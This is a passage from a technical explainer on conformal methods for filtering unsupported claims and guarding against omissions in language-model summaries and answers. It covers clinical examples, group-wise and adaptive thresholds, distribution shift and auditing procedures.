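In one case, the radiologist had described streaks at the tops of both lungs and the base of the left lung, probably from scarring, and no acute disease. The program stopped after three reports. It highlighted routine statements, such as which views the images showed and that the heart's outline was normal, but not a sentence in the third report about scarring at the top of the right lung. The selection therefore left out the one abnormal finding.

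A separate check on whole reports accepted the third one. It used CheXbert, a model that labels a report for 14 conditions, and required all 14 labels to match those for the radiologist's report. Quach and colleagues say the accepted report put the scarring in the wrong lung, which CheXbert could not detect because its labels don't record which lung is affected. The radiologist's word "biapical" means the tops of both lungs, so the machine's report seems more incomplete than wrong.

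On a harder image, showing an enlarged heart and fluid in the lungs, none of the five sampled reports passed the CheXbert check, and the program highlighted nothing.

### Faithfulness, truth and importance

A summary sentence is faithful if the source supports it, true if it matches the facts, and important if the reader needs it. A sentence can have any one of these properties without the others, and each needs a different label.

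| Label | What it measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The source supports every claim in the sentence | Faithfulness | Mistakes in the source, missing content |
| Outside evidence supports the sentence | Truth | True additions that the source doesn't contain |
| An expert says a source sentence belongs in the summary | Importance | Errors in how the summary states it |
| The sentence shares words with a human summary | Similarity of topic and wording | Small factual changes, other worthwhile details |

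*Averaging Bias* (2026) uses a typical faithfulness label. It prompts a model to accept a sentence only if the document directly supports or trivially entails every factual claim in it, and to reject the sentence when in doubt. Many studies judge summaries against the source in this way because a human summary is only one of many valid summaries of a long document, as *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (2025) explains.

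Radiology has a further complication, because the source is an image and the human report may be wrong. In *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (Kontogeorgis, Krezer and colleagues, 2026), radiologists judged 970 machine-written reports on 97 sets of X-rays while looking at the images. They decided which categories of finding mattered in each case, and a report was acceptable if it got those right. By this standard, 39% of the machine-written reports and only 69% of the original human reports (67 of 97) were acceptable. Automatic checks use those human reports as the answer key.

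The researchers then compared 14 automatic measures with the radiologists' verdicts, using a rank correlation, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. A CheXbert score had a correlation of −0.13, statistically indistinguishable from zero. BLEU, a word-overlap measure like ROUGE, had 0.27. GREEN, which looks for clinically significant errors, scored highest at 0.70. CheXbert counts a missed pneumothorax (air around the lung, which can be an emergency) and an invented minor bone change as one error each, but the radiologists did not treat them as equal. The 97 cases were those the radiologists had time to finish, not a random sample.

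Kontogeorgis and colleagues also reran Quach and colleagues' method for building sets of reports. They calibrated it with a CheXbert label, somewhat looser than the one used in 2023, and used the radiologists' verdicts to judge whether each set contained an acceptable report. The target was for 70% of sets to contain one. The method reached about 75%, but it returned nearly all of the ten available reports each time. Another method, SCOPE-Gen, returned about five and reached 67% or 68%. When calibrated with the radiologists' own labels, Quach and colleagues' method yielded a usable setting in at most six of 100 random splits, each with 77 calibration cases.

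### Guarantees against unsupported sentences

Bedi and colleagues' system, CARE, comes closest to a current version of sentence filtering for summaries. It marks doubtful sentences for a clinician to check and leaves the draft intact. It works as follows:

1. GPT-5 labels each sentence of the calibration summaries as supported by the source or not.
2. A cheaper model, GPT-5-mini, rates each sentence five times as supported (1), partly supported (0.5) or unsupported (0), and the program averages the ratings.
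3. CARE flags every sentence whose average is at or below a threshold. It chooses the threshold that flags the fewest sentences while keeping the number of calibration summaries with an unflagged, unsupported sentence low enough.

At an error level of 15% with 350 calibration summaries, at most 51 of them may contain a missed error, meaning an unflagged sentence that GPT-5 labels unsupported. This applies the all-correct rule from split conformal filtering to the unflagged sentences. A new summary then has at most a 15% chance of containing a missed error.

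Bedi and colleagues tested CARE on Llama-3.3-70B's summaries of five kinds of medical text, with 100 random splits for each. On average, 6% to 13% of summaries contained an error that CARE missed, depending on the kind of text. CARE flagged 8% to 24% of sentences and caught 83% to 95% of the unsupported ones. Based on these figures, roughly a fifth to a half of the flagged sentences were unsupported.

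Deleting the sentences that CARE flagged would still keep 76% to 92% of the text. To meet the same limit by rejecting whole summaries, the researchers had to reject 28% to 84% of them. Mohri and Hashimoto's filter removed about half of the claims in GPT-4's biographies at a 20% error level. CARE's task was easier because its scorer had access to the source and only 4% to 9% of sentences were unsupported before filtering.

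The researchers also tested the effect of an overly lenient labeller, which most experiments on labelling errors leave out. They relabelled a random 20% of the unsupported calibration sentences as supported. The share of doctor-patient conversation summaries with a missed error rose from 12.2% to 14.7%, still within the limit. The effect was larger when they concentrated the wrong labels on sentences that GPT-5-mini also rated as supported, with the share reaching 27% on one hospital's discharge summaries. Such shared mistakes are plausible because the scorer and the labeller come from the same family of models.

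The results were more reassuring with clinicians' labels. Two clinicians annotated 46 documents, and CARE flagged 73 of the 83 sentences they marked as unsupported, counting each clinician's marks separately. Most of those documents were also in the calibration set, although with GPT-5's labels.

Li, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Statistical Factuality Guarantee for Large Vision-Language Models*, delete doubtful claims from texts that models write about images, including photo descriptions and radiology reports. Filtering reduced the share of photo descriptions containing an error from 87.8% to 10% for LLaVA-1.5, an open model. The researchers state that their guarantee does not cover omissions.

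### Why omission needs its own guarantee

Another of Quach and colleagues' news examples shows how correct sentences can leave out the main news. The human summary opens with a commission's conclusion that cycling's governing body had colluded with Lance Armstrong to cover up allegations. The program highlighted that the body's former head was unhappy with the report and had sent it to lawyers, but it selected nothing that mentioned the cover-up.

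No limit on unsupported sentences can prevent omissions, because even a blank page would meet it. A stricter filter removes more sentences, so it can leave out more of the source. *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) measured this effect by keeping only the sentences that a model rated at its highest confidence level. The reports' GREEN score fell from 0.262 to 0.097, because the filter removed uncertain sentences that may have been correct.

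*Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* controls omission directly. It builds a summary by copying sentences from the source, which leaves little room for hallucination, and guarantees that

P(the summary keeps at least a share β of the important sentences) ≥ 1 − α

The program scores each source sentence for importance and keeps those at or above a threshold. For each calibration document, it records the highest threshold that still keeps a share β of the important sentences. With nine such documents and an α of 0.2, the program uses the second-lowest of the nine thresholds. By the rank argument, a new document's threshold is lower than that with probability 2/10, so the summary keeps enough important sentences 80% of the time.

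The researchers used 100 calibration documents for each dataset, with α at 0.2 and β at 0.8. The guarantee held, but the summaries were long, closer to lightly cut documents than to what most people would call a summary. With the best scoring method for each dataset, the program removed only 30% of the sentences in CNN/DailyMail articles and 37% in transcripts of company earnings calls. An average CNN/DailyMail article had 31 sentences, about three of them important, so the program kept around 22 sentences to protect those few.

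Asking a model for a shorter version gives no such control. When the researchers told GPT-4o mini to retain a stated share of the important content of the earnings calls, it did so for only 55% to 70% of the calls, against a target of 80%. They also tried extracting sentences with the guarantee and then having GPT-4o mini rewrite them. This preserved much more of the important content than direct prompting at a similar length, though less than extraction alone. The guarantee covers only the extracted sentences, not the rewrite.

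### Finding what a rewritten summary left out

CARE handles summaries written in the model's own words by flagging source sentences that the summary may have missed. In the calibration documents, GPT-5 labels whether each source sentence is important, using a human-written summary as a guide, and whether the machine's summary covers it. An omission is an important sentence that the summary doesn't cover. On new documents, GPT-5-mini scores each sentence on both properties, and CARE shows the clinician any sentence that passes the threshold for each.

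The thresholds for importance and coverage have to be calibrated together. When the researchers set the importance threshold first and then added an uncalibrated coverage threshold, the average share of omissions left unshown rose to between 19% and 50%, above the 15% limit on every dataset. CARE therefore applies Learn Then Test to a grid of 441 pairs of thresholds in a fixed order, starting with the most cautious. This keeps the average share of omissions left unshown to at most 15%, with 95% confidence over calibration sets.

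| Source text | Average length in sentences | Share shown to the clinician | Average share of omissions left unshown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology findings | 8 | 26% | 2% |
| Doctor–patient conversations | 52 | 29% | 6% |
| Records of hospital stays | 115 | 62% | 10% |
| Biomedical articles | 169 | 72% | 7% |
| Notes for discharge summaries | 359 | 66% | 9% |

For the discharge notes, the clinician would have to look at about 236 sentences per patient, which defeats much of the purpose of a summary. The limit also applies to an average share, so a long document with many omissions can meet it and still leave some of them unshown. At least one omission remained unshown in 56% to 94% of the long documents.

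People also disagree about what is important. On the doctor–patient conversations, CARE failed to show 7% of omissions according to one clinician's labels and 21% according to the other's, though these figures come from only 15 documents. A hospital could calibrate on its own clinicians' labels, but it would first have to decide whose view of importance to use.

CARE sets separate limits on hallucinations and omissions, and does not guarantee that a summary satisfies both. Someone must also act on a flag before an error is corrected. In a small trial, three clinicians did 75 reviews, about half of them with CARE. They found 50% of the omissions without CARE, compared with 79% identified by either the clinician or the software when CARE was used, and reviews took no longer. The share that clinicians found themselves rose to 60% with CARE, but this increase could be due to chance.

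The trial does not show that CARE improved the final summaries. Omissions, as measured by automatic relabelling, fell by similar amounts with and without CARE, and the clinicians edited unsupported sentences at about the same rate whether or not CARE had flagged them.

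## When the average guarantee does not hold for the question at hand

A filter that meets a 90% target can be much less reliable on some questions than on others. Suppose 80% of users' questions are about common topics, and 95% of the filtered answers to these contain no incorrect claim. The other 20% are about obscure topics, where the figure is 70%. The average is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%, so the guarantee holds. But someone who asks only about obscure topics will find an error in 30% of the answers. If obscure topics grew to half of all questions, the average would fall to 82.5%.

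Cherian, Gibbs and Candès looked for this problem in GPT-3.5-Turbo's biographies of people on Wikipedia. They used each person's page views in January 2023 as a rough measure of how well documented that person was. About a fifth of the people had fewer than 1,000 views. In each of 200 trials, they set a single threshold on 5,890 biographies and tested it on 2,500 others, allowing up to three false claims per biography. Biographies of people with fewer page views, who probably appear less often in the model's training text, were substantially less likely to meet that standard.

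Noh and colleagues report results for similar biographies under the stricter all-correct guarantee. With a single threshold and an 80% target, 74% of filtered biographies were error-free in the group with the fewest page views, compared with 84% in the middle group and 85% in the most-viewed group. At a 90% target the gap was smaller, with 87% for the least-viewed group and 91% for the most-viewed.

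The filter kept only 2% to 3% of claims at the 80% target, so many of these biographies were probably empty. Because empty answers count as correct, the error rate among non-empty biographies was at least 26% for the least-viewed people and probably much higher.

### A threshold for each group

The simplest remedy is to sort questions into groups and set each group's threshold using only calibration answers from that group. The rank argument then applies within each group, so

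P(no incorrect claim remains, given that the question is in group k) ≥ 1 − α

for every group. Statisticians call this Mondrian conformal prediction. The program has to be able to tell which group a new question belongs to without seeing any labels, for example from its topic or the person's page views.

Noh and colleagues set thresholds this way, using their scores from three models. At the 80% target, 81% of biographies in both the middle and most-viewed groups had no errors. The filter kept 36% of claims about the least-viewed people and 51% about the most-viewed. A filter that is equally reliable for everyone will usually delete more from answers about obscure people, because claims about them are harder to verify using the model's own confidence.

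Each group also needs enough labelled answers of its own. The minimum for a 10% error level is nine, which is far too few for a dependable threshold. Dividing questions by eight topics, three levels of popularity and two languages gives 48 groups, so 100 answers in each would mean labelling 4,800.

A random sample must be large to include many examples from a small group. Only 1.5% of the people in Cherian and colleagues' sample had fewer than 100 page views, so 1,000 randomly chosen biographies would include about 15 such people. A developer can instead collect extra examples from that group, since the guarantee requires the old and new questions to be exchangeable only within the group.

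### A threshold that depends on the question

Cherian and colleagues make the threshold a function of the question's features instead of dividing the data into separate groups. They use quantile regression, which estimates a chosen percentile the way ordinary regression estimates an average.

As before, each calibration answer has one value, s, the highest score of any incorrect claim in it. An ordinary threshold t is roughly the number that minimises the total of these penalties:

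- (1 − α) × (s − t) for each answer with s above t
- α × (t − s) for each answer with s below t

With α at 0.1, the penalty for setting t too low is nine times the penalty for setting it too high by the same amount, so the best t has about 90% of the values at or below it. Quantile regression replaces t with a formula. For biographies, the formula was β₀ + β₁v + β₂v² + β₃v³, where v is the number of page views and the program fits the four β values.

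The new answer's value is unknown, so the program tries possible values, refitting the formula each time with the new answer included. It uses the largest value that is no higher than the formula's result for that question. If the formula is just a single constant, the method is essentially split conformal filtering.

The guarantee is that

E[f(X) × (C − (1 − α))] = 0

for every f that is a weighted sum of the chosen features. Here X stands for the new question's features, and C is 1 if the filtered answer has no incorrect claim and 0 otherwise. If f is 1 for medical questions and 0 for all others, the equation says that the success rate on medical questions is exactly 1 − α. The groups can overlap, so the same filter can have a guarantee for medical questions and another for questions in Spanish. If f is the number of page views, the equation rules out a straight-line trend in errors as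 views increase, but does not promise 90% at every number of views.

Getting exactly 1 − α requires a small random adjustment to the threshold. Without it, the filter may be slightly stricter than necessary. The guarantee is still an average over calibration sets, although results vary less with larger sets.

In Cherian and colleagues' tests, this method met its target regardless of how popular the person's page was, keeping more claims about people whose pages had more views. Noh and colleagues found that it met its target less closely across different types of medical question. With an 80% target, it achieved 76% on questions asking for information, 84% on those asking for an interpretation and 85% on those asking what to do. They attribute the differences to the method's features, which were too simple to capture these categories.

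### Why no filter can promise 90% for every question

A guarantee for each individual question would be better, but without further assumptions it is impossible unless the filter removes almost every claim. Suppose a developer calibrates the filter on 1,000 labelled answers, and a user asks a question that is not among them. Every claim in the new answer could be false, however high its score. The developer could not detect this from the calibration set, because it contains no answer to that question.

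A filter with a 90% guarantee for every question would have to allow for the possibility that every claim in an answer is false. In that case, it could show any text at most 10% of the time. Since it cannot tell this case from one where the claims are true, the same limit applies to practically every question it has not seen before.

Group guarantees avoid this because each group contains many calibration answers. A developer could also assume that similar questions have similar error rates, but the guarantee would then depend on that assumption.

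### Fixing how much to keep and reporting the probability

Level-adaptive filtering is Cherian and colleagues' method of keeping a chosen share of each answer, at least 70% for medical questions, and reporting the probability that no incorrect claim remains. They used one set of labelled answers to find the error level at which each answer would keep that share, then fitted a regression to predict this level from features including the lengths of the question and answer and the average and spread of the resampling scores. They aimed for predicted levels high enough to keep the chosen share for 85% of questions, and limited the levels to between 10% and 50%. They then used a separate set of labelled answers to set the thresholds, replacing α in the penalties with each answer's own level.

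The reported probabilities are calibrated, which means they match how often the answers are correct. For example, if the filter reports probabilities averaging 72% across all the questions in one group that fall between 70% and 75%, then 72% of those answers contain no incorrect claim.

This works only if the threshold formula includes the reported level as a feature. In a simulation where the formula was a constant, the reported probabilities were right on average but unrelated to each case's actual chance of success. Adding the level as a feature fixed the problem.

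In the shingles-vaccine example, the ordinary filter deleted nearly the whole answer at 90%, while the level-adaptive filter kept almost all of it at 63%. Part of the difference comes from the scores, because the ordinary filter used resampling alone and the level-adaptive filter used a learned combination.

When the filter reports a 63% probability that no false claim remains, more than one in three such answers will contain a false claim, and the reader cannot tell which claim to doubt. The probabilities were even lower for biographies, where the filter could rarely report one above 50%.

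Noh and colleagues argue that an adjustable error level is unsuitable for high-stakes uses. In their comparison on biographies, the level-adaptive method kept 26% of claims and left 72% of biographies free of error. Their own filter, with a fixed 90% target, kept 28% of claims and left 90% of biographies free of error. The level-adaptive method had chosen higher error levels to keep more text, so its 72% does not mean that the calibration failed. But the comparison suggests that better scores, in this case from three other models, can be more useful than a weaker guarantee.

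### Learning the threshold from the wording of the question

*Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* adapts the threshold without needing any groups. The method has four steps:

1. An embedding model turns each question into a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning, and a standard technique reduces this to 32.
2. A small neural network learns from one set of labelled answers to predict the threshold each question needs.
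3. The program divides every claim's score by the predicted threshold for its question.
4. A second set of labelled answers sets one ordinary threshold for the divided scores.

The scores measure uncertainty, so the filter keeps claims with low scores. The proof is the usual rank argument, which applies because the network is not trained on the second set and so treats those answers and the new one alike. The average guarantee holds even if the network is bad, but the filter could then be too lenient on some topics and too strict on others.

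The researchers used 30% of their 2,400 long answers to train the network, 40% to set the threshold and 30% for testing, and repeated this with 100 random splits. These are the average shares of answers from Gemma 3 12B with no incorrect claim, for a target of 80%:

| Category | One threshold | Learned from the question | Separate threshold for each category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artworks | 65.1% | 81.2% | 80.0% |
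| Events | 74.0% | 77.7% | 79.4% |
| Biographies | 75.4% | 79.8% | 79.7% |
| Landmarks | 79.8% | 79.3% | 80.5% |
| Books | 86.1% | 81.0% | 80.8% |
| Inventions | 86.1% | 80.1% | 79.3% |
| Cities | 86.1% | 81.4% | 81.0% |
| Movies | 87.7% | 80.0% | 80.2% |

On average, the single threshold missed the target by 6.5 percentage points per category, while the learned threshold missed it by 0.9. Separate thresholds did slightly better, missing by 0.5 points, but they require knowing each new question's category. Cherian and colleagues' method, also given the categories, missed by 2.1 points because it was stricter than necessary. For Mistral 7B, the learned threshold reduced the average miss from 3.6 points to 0.9.

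Results from a single split were less even. For each category, the learned threshold's success rate typically varied by five or six points from split to split, compared with three to five for the single threshold. Some of this variation arises because each category had only about 90 test answers.

The method shifts deletions between categories without reducing the total much. For Gemma, the share of claims removed rose from 81% to 89% for artworks and fell from 88% to 83% for inventions. The method kept an average of 4.8 claims per answer, compared with 4.6 for the single threshold, and both removed about 81% of the correct claims. Users would get similar reliability across topics, but very short answers on all of them.

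### When new questions differ from the old ones

All these methods still assume that new questions resemble the calibration questions, at least within each group. In practice, several things can change:

- **Topics.** Users may start asking about a new law or a recent election that nobody asked about during calibration.
- **The system.** Chen and colleagues list the wording of questions, the model that writes the answers and the splitter as possible causes of a mismatch. A new prompt, scoring model or search index can have the same effect.
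- **Conversations.** If a model gives a wrong birthplace in its first reply, its next three replies may repeat the mistake. Ten replies from one conversation therefore provide less evidence than ten from separate conversations.

A developer could treat each conversation as a single calibration example and record the highest score of any incorrect claim in it. The guarantee would then cover whole conversations, provided that filtering the replies did not change what users asked next.

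*From Debate to Decision* (2026), which applies conformal prediction to debates between several models, notes that its guarantee holds for any round chosen in advance, but not necessarily when the system decides when to stop based on the debate so far. Similarly, a user who regenerates an answer until the filtered version looks good enough is no longer using the process that the developer calibrated.

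### Choosing the error level after seeing the answer

A user may also want to change the error level after seeing how much text is left. Suppose a website offers 10% and 30% error levels, and 100 users each ask a question. At the 10% level, 40 answers have some text left, and 10 of these contain an error. At the 30% level, 30 answers contain an error, including the same 10, so both settings meet their targets.

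Now suppose every user starts at 10% and switches to 30% if the answer is empty. Of the 40 users who stay at 10%, ten (25%) get an answer with an error. Of the 60 who switch, 20 (33%) do. Both groups have a higher error rate than the level they chose. The final levels average 22%, but 30% of all users get an error.

This is a general problem in statistics. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) points out that the standard guarantee protects only levels fixed before anyone sees the data. Koning (2023), in *Post-hoc α Hypothesis Testing and the Post-hoc p-value*, proposes a guarantee that allows the level to depend on the data. It requires that

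E[(actual error rate at the chosen level) / (chosen level)] ≤ 1

In the example, the ratio is 2.5 for 40% of users and 1.11 for the other 60%, so the average is about 1.67 and the guarantee does not hold.

Methods with this guarantee use e-values, which are non-negative numbers that average at most 1 if the underlying assumption is true. *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (2025) and *Adaptive Coverage Policies in Conformal Prediction* (2025) use them to build prediction sets. The same idea can work for claim filters: for a claim with score s, the filter could divide s by the average of s and all the calibration values, and keep the claim only if the result is above 1/α.

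If an incorrect claim survives, the same ratio for the highest-scoring incorrect claim in that answer must also be above 1/α. That ratio averages 1 when the answers are exchangeable. So if an answer counts as 1/α when an incorrect claim survives and as 0 otherwise, the average count is at most 1, no matter when the user chooses α.

This protection makes the filter stricter. The nine calibration values used earlier to illustrate split conformal filtering add up to 3.72, so even a claim with the highest possible score of 1 gets a ratio of only 1/0.472, or 2.1. The filter could therefore keep that claim only at error levels above 47%. Raising every score to the 20th power before computing the ratio lowers this minimum to about 11%. But the threshold at the 30% error level, converted back to the original scale, would then be 0.87 instead of the usual 0.60.

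Fixing the error level in advance is simpler for most products. If users need to keep a certain amount of text, level-adaptive filtering provides a calibrated probability without letting them choose the level. *Backward Conformal Prediction* (2025) similarly fixes the size of prediction sets and estimates the resulting error rate.

### Giving more weight to relevant calibration answers

When only the mix of questions has changed, a developer can correct for it by reweighting the calibration answers. Each answer's weight is how common that kind of question is now divided by how common it was in the calibration set.

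Suppose a calibration set has 80 common questions and 20 obscure ones, but new questions are split evenly between the two kinds. Each common question gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each obscure one gets 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, so each kind has a total weight of 50. The threshold is the value with 90% of the weight at or below it, counting the new question as an extra example with an infinitely high value.

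This method assumes that the same question would still produce the same kinds of claims, scores and labels. That assumption may be reasonable when users' interests change, but not when the developer replaces the model. The calibration set must also contain some examples of every kind of new question.

In practice, nobody knows the exact weights. A program can estimate them by training a classifier to distinguish old questions from new ones, which requires no labels for the new answers. But Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* that text varies in too many ways for this to work directly. Using embeddings helps, but the weights can still be extreme. If the new question has a weight of 20 and the calibration answers total 100, the new question accounts for 17% of the total weight, so a filter with a 10% error level has to delete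 every claim.

Lin and colleagues therefore replace the new question's weight with the largest weight among the calibration answers. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, they report more reliable results than standard conformal prediction, but they did not test claim filtering.

Noh and colleagues did test reweighting on a claim filter. They set thresholds on easy medical questions and tested them on hard ones, dividing the answers into three groups by their risk of false claims. They estimated weights from the lengths of questions and answers and from how consistent the model's answers were. At a 90% target, the results were:

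| Risk of false claims | Error-free, original | Error-free, reweighted | Claims kept, original | Claims kept, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 85% | 93% | 57% | 35% |
| Medium | 82% | 94% | 55% | 27% |
| High | 88% | 89% | 39% | 38% |

Retention fell by half for medium-risk questions, although Noh and colleagues describe it as comparable. Reweighting also didn't always help. At an 80% target, the success rate for high-risk questions fell from 77% to 75%.

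Group guarantees give some protection when the mix of questions changes, even without reweighting. If a filter succeeds on 90% of common questions and 90% of obscure ones, it succeeds on 90% of any mixture of them. Cherian and colleagues prove a general version of this for any change in the mix that their chosen features can describe.

When the change is gradual but hard to describe, a developer can use nonexchangeable conformal prediction, which gives recent calibration answers more weight than old ones. Lin and colleagues explain that this method cannot guarantee the full 1 − α. The shortfall depends on how different the old and new data are, which nobody can measure without labels for the new answers.

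### Recalibrating as answers arrive

*From Debate to Decision* suggests online conformal methods for changing environments. These adjust the filter continually as new labels arrive. One common rule changes the working error level after each checked answer:

new level = old level + γ × (α − error)

Here "error" is 1 if the filtered answer contained an incorrect claim and 0 if not, and γ sets the size of the adjustment. With α at 0.1 and γ at 0.05, every error lowers the level by 0.045 and every correct answer raises it by 0.005. If the level falls to zero or below, the filter deletes every claim until the level is positive again.

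This rule works even if the questions are not exchangeable. If the level starts at 0.1, at most 102 of the first 1,000 checked answers can contain an error, whatever order the questions arrive in. This is because errors can happen only while the level is above zero, and too many would push it below zero.

The rule requires someone to check answers soon after the system produces them. It controls only the long-run average over the checked answers, so the filter could meet the limit by alternating between periods with many errors and periods with empty answers. The filter may still do badly on obscure topics unless each group has its own working level.

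### Auditing a filter in use

Whichever method a developer chooses, the only way to find out whether a filter still works is to check fresh answers. The following procedure needs a few hundred labelled answers:

1. Decide in advance which groups to check and how many errors in a group will trigger recalibration.
2. Draw a random sample of recent questions from each group.
3. Have a reliable labeller judge the claims in the original answers without seeing their scores.
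4. For each group, calculate the error rate among all answers and among non-empty ones, along with retention.
5. Recalibrate any group that reaches the limit, then check it again with new answers.

Any change to the model, prompt, splitter, scoring method or merger should trigger recalibration, even if no audit is due. Between audits, a program can track retention and the share of non-empty answers daily, since neither needs labels. A sudden change in either is a reason to bring the next audit forward.

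Suppose a filter has an error level of 10%, and 80% of its users' questions are about common topics. The developer checks 200 answers about common topics and 200 about obscure ones, with ten claims in each answer:

| | Common topics | Obscure topics |
|---|---|---|
| Answers checked | 200 | 200 |
| Non-empty after filtering | 180 | 90 |
| Containing an error | 12 | 36 |
| Error rate, all answers | 6% | 18% |
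| Error rate, non-empty answers | 7% | 40% |
| Retention | 55% | 20% |

The overall error rate, weighted by how often users ask each kind of question, is 0.8 × 6% + 0.2 × 18% = 8.4%. The filter would pass an audit that reported only this figure.

The developer recalibrates a group if 30 or more of its 200 answers contain an error. This would happen only 1.6% of the time if the group's true error rate were exactly 10%, about half the time if it were 15%, and about 97% of the time if it were 20%. Obscure topics need recalibration because 36 of their answers contain an error, while common topics pass with 12. The 95% confidence interval for the error rate on obscure topics is about 13% to 24%.

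The 200 labelled answers about obscure topics can set a new threshold for that group. The split conformal rule sets it at the 181st of their 200 values, which would leave errors in 19 of the answers instead of 36. Reusing these audit answers makes the threshold slightly too strict on average, because the developer recalibrates only when the sample has too many errors.

Recalibration alone may not make the answers reliable enough for users. If the new threshold leaves 60 non-empty answers and 19 contain an error, the error rate among non-empty answers is still 32%. The developer could use a much stricter threshold, but it would leave few non-empty answers. It would probably be better to give the scoring model a reliable reference for obscure topics, or to decline those questions until the scores improve.
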